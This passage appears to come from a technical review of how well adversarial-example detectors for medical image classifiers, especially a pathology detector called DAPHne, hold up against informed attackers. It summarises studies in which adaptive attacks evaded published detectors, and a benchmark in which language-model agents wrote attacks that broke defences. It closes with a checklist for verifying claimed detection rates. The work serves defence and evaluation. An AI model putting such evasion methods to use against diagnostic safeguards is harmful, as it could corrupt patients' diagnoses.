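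Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They found that most standard attacks produce images that are either abnormally close to the decision boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence, but that attacks adapted to the detector can avoid both.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke a detector that Hu and colleagues designed in 2019. It accepted an image only if random noise barely changed the predictions and a standard attack could change the label within a few steps. The noise test rejects images too close to the decision boundary, and the step test rejects images too far from it. Tramèr and colleagues still found altered images that passed both tests. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

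An image can pass both tests because random noise rarely points in the particular direction that leads to the boundary. The image can be stable under noise even though a small change in that direction would give it another label. If a detector with conflicting tests failed this badly, a detector whose signals decrease together should be easier to evade.

### Two tests of gradient detectors

The closest thing to an adaptive test of DAPHne is an experiment by Finlay, Calder and colleagues in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to their output-gradient detector, whose threshold aimed for 5% false positives on CIFAR-10. Their tests also included the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's labels:

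| Images | Share flagged | Median size of the change (L2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 6% | None |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the detector | 22% | 0.81 |

The classifier misread all the attacked images, so the 78% of adapted images that the detector missed fooled both systems. An alarm also became much weaker evidence of an attack, multiplying the odds by less than 4 for the adapted attack, compared with 16 for PGD. Even the 22% detection rate may be too favourable to the detector, because Finlay and colleagues adapted the attack to a closely related signal, not the exact one the detector measured.

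Evading the detector required a larger change to the image, with a median of 0.81, compared with 0.31 for PGD and 0.34 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. A change of 0.81 would be about 3.7/255 per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. This is still slightly below 4/255, the smaller of the two budgets that Babuc allowed for PGD.

Dhaliwal and Shintre tested the simpler of their two detectors against an attacker who knew how it worked. This detector sets thresholds on the weight gradient's length and its best match among training images. Its AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on MNIST (handwritten digits) but only 0.50 to 0.59 on the photographs. Their much better results against standard attacks came from the other detector, so the attacker's knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

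On the photographs, the extra change needed depended greatly on the attack:

| Attack | Average change, standard | Average change, adapted | AUC, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM-A, stops at the boundary | 1.32 | 5.16 | 0.59 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.01 | 4.47 | 0.56 |
| BIM-B, continues past the boundary | 4.42 | 4.61 | 0.50 |

Adapting BIM-B added only 4% to the average change, and the detector then did no better than guessing. This is probably because BIM-B had already made most of the gradients smaller, so the attacker had less to hide.

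The better results on digits are less encouraging than they look. The adapted attacks changed the digits by 4.1 to 11.0 on average, and a change of 11.0 spread over 784 pixels is about 0.39 per pixel, where 1 is the difference between black and white. Tissue patches are more like photographs than like digits, because they have colour, fine texture and many more values for an attacker to adjust. Dhaliwal and Shintre could not fully explain the poor result on photographs, but they suggest that they compared each image with too few training images and that the photographs were too varied.

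### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. The detector built by Metzen and colleagues, for example, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

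All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew the detector. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. One of the ten blurred each image before classification. An attack that accounted for the blur did not need to change the image any more than before, which fits Wang and colleagues' later experience with their filter for pathology models.

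Monte Carlo dropout, which looks for disagreement among repeated randomised predictions, held up best. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to how they had set up the search, corrected it, and then fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. The failed adaptive attack on LID by Ma, Li and colleagues should be interpreted with the same caution.

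Another detector worked because of a quirk in the data. It looked for unusual patterns in the least important principal components, the directions in which clean images vary least. On MNIST, these directions corresponded mainly to pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always black in the originals but not after an attack. On CIFAR-10, clean and attacked images had no detectable difference in these components. A pathology test could have a similar flaw if, for instance, the clean patches had gone through JPEG compression and the attacked ones had not. A detector might then recognise the compression instead of the attack.

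By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against informed attackers, but often not well enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested against such attackers, and broke or substantially weakened every one. Some designers had reused an attack built for an older defence. Others had optimised their attack for an objective that didn't guarantee success, or had made programming errors.

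One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how far the logits move, much like the noise test that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska later applied to medical images. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 17%, and then to 0% with a stronger attack, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. This makes it hard to accept Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their test.

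Some weak tests can be recognised from their results. In Hu and colleagues' paper, two versions of PGD had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, though their rates usually differ by a few percentage points. Because of this gap, Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code and found that the attack lacked a standard step. In another paper, an attack designed around the defence did about as well as one that ignored it. This suggests that the first attack was poorly designed, since knowing the defence should normally help.

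### Informed attacks on medical detectors

Ma, Niu and colleagues reported near-perfect detection on medical images, but this result also depended on the attacker ignoring the detector. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) asked why detection was so easy and whether an attacker could avoid it.

Their explanation starts from the features that enter the network's last layer. Suppose that an attacker wants a two-class network to choose class 1 instead of class 0. If w_i0 and w_i1 are the weights that connect feature z_i to the two classes, and p_1 is the probability of class 1, the derivative of the loss for class 1 is

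∂L/∂z_i = (1 − p_1)(w_i0 − w_i1)

The weights are fixed and 1 − p_1 is always positive, so the derivative keeps the same sign throughout the attack. Every step therefore tends to push the feature in the same direction. After enough steps, the features reach values that clean images rarely produce. With more than two classes, this holds for only some features.

Yao and colleagues then measured how far an attack designed only to change a network's features could move them. It moved them further on eye photographs and chest X-rays than on everyday photographs. This helps to explain why standard attacks on medical images are easy to detect, since they push features out of the normal range. But it also makes it easier for an attacker who knows the detector to keep the features within that range.

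Yao and colleagues tested an attack that keeps an image's features within the range typical of clean images. It got past several leading detectors with changes too small for people to recognise. They used two public datasets of two-dimensional medical images and a private dataset of three-dimensional scans. They conclude that detectors which check only for unusual features are inadequate, and recommend making the features harder for an attacker to change.

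*Medical Aegis* (2021) describes a detector for eye photographs and chest X-rays and tests it against three adaptive attacks. At least one of these attacks came from earlier research, so Tramèr and colleagues' warning about reused attacks may apply. The paper also measures detection at a threshold that discards 10% of normal images. At that rate, a clean slide of 10,000 patches would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

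For tissue images, the evidence is thinner, since Wang and colleagues reported no such attack on their detection network.

### Does evasion cost enough?

A detector can be useful even if an informed attacker can evade it, provided that evasion requires a change large enough for someone to notice. Carlini and Wagner's experiments and the one by Finlay and colleagues measured the extra change:

| Detector | Images | Typical change without evasion (L2) | Typical change with evasion (L2) |
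|---|---|---:|---:|
| Metzen and colleagues' network | Photographs | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Output gradient | Photographs | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Photographs | About 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |

With dropout, the attacker had to change the photographs about five times as much, but the changes had been very small to begin with, and Carlini and Wagner still describe the altered photographs as indistinguishable from the originals. The changes began to be noticeable only on images of digits.

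An attacker can alter pathology images at least as much as photographs while keeping the changes hard to see. Wang and colleagues made hard-to-see changes of up to 20/255 to colorectal patches, several times the average per-value change in the photograph tests. A pathologist who examines the glass slide under a microscope would not see the altered file.

Having to evade a detector can reduce an attack's success more when the budget is fixed and small. With Kalita and Singh's consistency check, for example, very few attacks could evade detection and still change the label. They tested only one attack method, and a better one might exist, but a reduction this large would be valuable if it held against stronger attacks. Their check measures how predictions respond to image changes, so the result doesn't show that a gradient norm would reduce attack success by a similar amount.

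### Can the hospital keep the detector secret?

Keeping the detector secret stops an attacker from testing images against it directly. Carlini and Wagner measured how much this helps by giving the attacker a substitute detector built the same way from different data. One detector they attacked, by Grosse and colleagues, adds an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier. With the classifier's weights also hidden, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the detector, and the average change to the image was only 4% larger with it.

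Keeping the other detectors secret did little to protect them either. Attacks prepared on one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector fooled another copy 84% of the time, or 98% when the attacker made the change to the image 28% larger. For the dropout detector, the rate was 90%, or 98% with a 15% larger change. The attack on the kernel density detector worked just as well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the defender had the rest.

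DAPHne has even fewer parts that can be kept secret than these detectors, because its formula is public and both signals come from the classifier itself. The hospital could conceal α, the normalisation and the threshold. But a usable threshold must accept nearly all clean images, so it will also accept an altered image whose two signals match those of a typical clean one.

Hiding the classifier's weights would be more useful, because the attacker would then need a substitute for both the classifier and the signals. The weights are harder to hide if the classifier is built on a downloadable foundation model, since most of them are already public. Dhaliwal and Shintre add that an insider can leak a network's weights.

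A hospital has little to lose by keeping the threshold confidential. It should still give the full system to an independent tester, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, because otherwise nobody can find out how well the detector works against an informed attacker.

### Robust classifiers and adversarially trained detectors

A classifier that is harder to fool may also make the detector harder to evade. Earlier research found that adversarial training makes it difficult to alter an image so that its logits match those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect their attack on the noise detector to be less effective when the classifier is adversarially trained, but they did not test this.

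Finlay and colleagues made networks more robust by penalising large gradients during training. For one network, this raised the median change needed to fool it from 0.09 to 0.31, while the error rate on clean images rose only from 4.07% to 4.13%. But at an attack budget of 8/255, the network still misclassified 98% of images. For comparison, they cite Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which misclassified 54% of images at that budget but also 12.8% of clean images.

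The penalty also reduced the average norm of the loss gradient on test images from 1.90 to 0.55, so DAPHne's old threshold would be too high for a classifier retrained this way.

The designer can also train the detector against informed attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained separate detection networks on images made to fool both the classifier and the detector. They generated the images with methods that Bryniarski and colleagues developed in 2021 for this kind of attack.

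Before this training, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD at 16/255. But against informed attacks, their average AUC was at most 0.13 on each of the three image collections, far worse than guessing. After the training, that average was at least 0.98. At a false positive rate of 5%, the average share of attacks that fooled both networks fell from 84–99% to 2% or less.

This is the strongest evidence that a detector can resist informed attackers, but Lapid and colleagues tested the detectors with the same family of attacks they had used for training. Detection was also worse at smaller budgets, where up to 17% of attacks got through on some images.

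An earlier case shows why the choice of test attacks matters. Yin and colleagues built a defence from adversarially trained detectors and tested it with an attack designed for it. They reported that, at a false positive rate of 5%, one version handled 30% of attacked images correctly and another 55%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 11% and 37% with a better attack. They had at first expected the defence to hold, because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

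The DAPHne detector also can't be adversarially trained as it stands, because its score has no network weights to train. A laboratory could add a trained detection network, but would need attacked images for training and would lose the simplicity of calibrating on clean images alone.

### Automated attacks

Designing an attack for a particular detector used to require a specialist. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could do it comprehensively. AutoAttack, for example, runs a fixed set of attacks. It only partly broke two defences that Tramèr's team had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to many of the detectors.

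Language-model agents can read about a defence and write a new attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences, and for 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The agent that did best on the published defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Another broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the published defences.

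These results date from March 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents can probably break a larger share. An attacker may therefore need less expertise than the older research assumed. Developers can use the same agents to test a detector before releasing it, although an agent's failure to break it is no more conclusive than a person's.

Automated testing also needs code that runs. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and spent a few hours on each, but could reproduce the defences from only 46. Missing instructions and outdated software caused most of the failures. Others may therefore be unable to check a detection rate even when the code is public.

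### Checking a claimed detection rate

The most informative figure is the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, at a stated false positive rate. Suppose a standard attack fools the classifier on 98 of 100 patches and the detector flags 90 of those, so 8 get through. If an informed attack fools the classifier on only 70 patches but the detector flags just 10 of those, 60 get through.

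A reader can check a claimed rate with these questions:

1. What was the false positive rate on clean images that played no part in calibration? Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at 1% false positives. A laboratory that screens thousands of patches per slide may need a lower rate.
2. Which images count as attacked? The main result should cover only images that the classifier read correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.
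3. How strong were the standard attacks? The paper should give the budget, step size and number of steps, and include attacks that continue well past the decision boundary. For DAPHne, it should also show the confidence and gradient norm of the images that got through.
4. Did anyone attack the classifier and the detector together, with full knowledge of both? If not, the detection rate applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.
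5. Did the testers design the attack for this detector? An attack borrowed from another defence may miss the detector's weak points.
6. Did the informed attack get more images past the detector than the standard attack did? If not, the testers should look for a fault in the attack before they credit the detector.
7. What happened as the budget grew? With no limit on the change, an attack should eventually always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.
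8. How much larger did the change have to be, and could a pathologist see it? The paper should show altered patches at full size beside the originals.
9. How well did the attack work without the detector's weights or threshold? A claim that secrecy protects the detector needs this test.
10. Did the detector beat a simple alarm for unusually high or low confidence on the same images? If not, the gradient adds computation without improving detection.
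11. Did the test use tissue from several laboratories and scanners, and did clean and attacked patches go through the same processing and file format? Otherwise, the detector may have learned a difference that has nothing to do with the attack.
12. Can an independent team run the code and repeat the result? They will need the trained classifier, the normalisation and the threshold as well as the formula.
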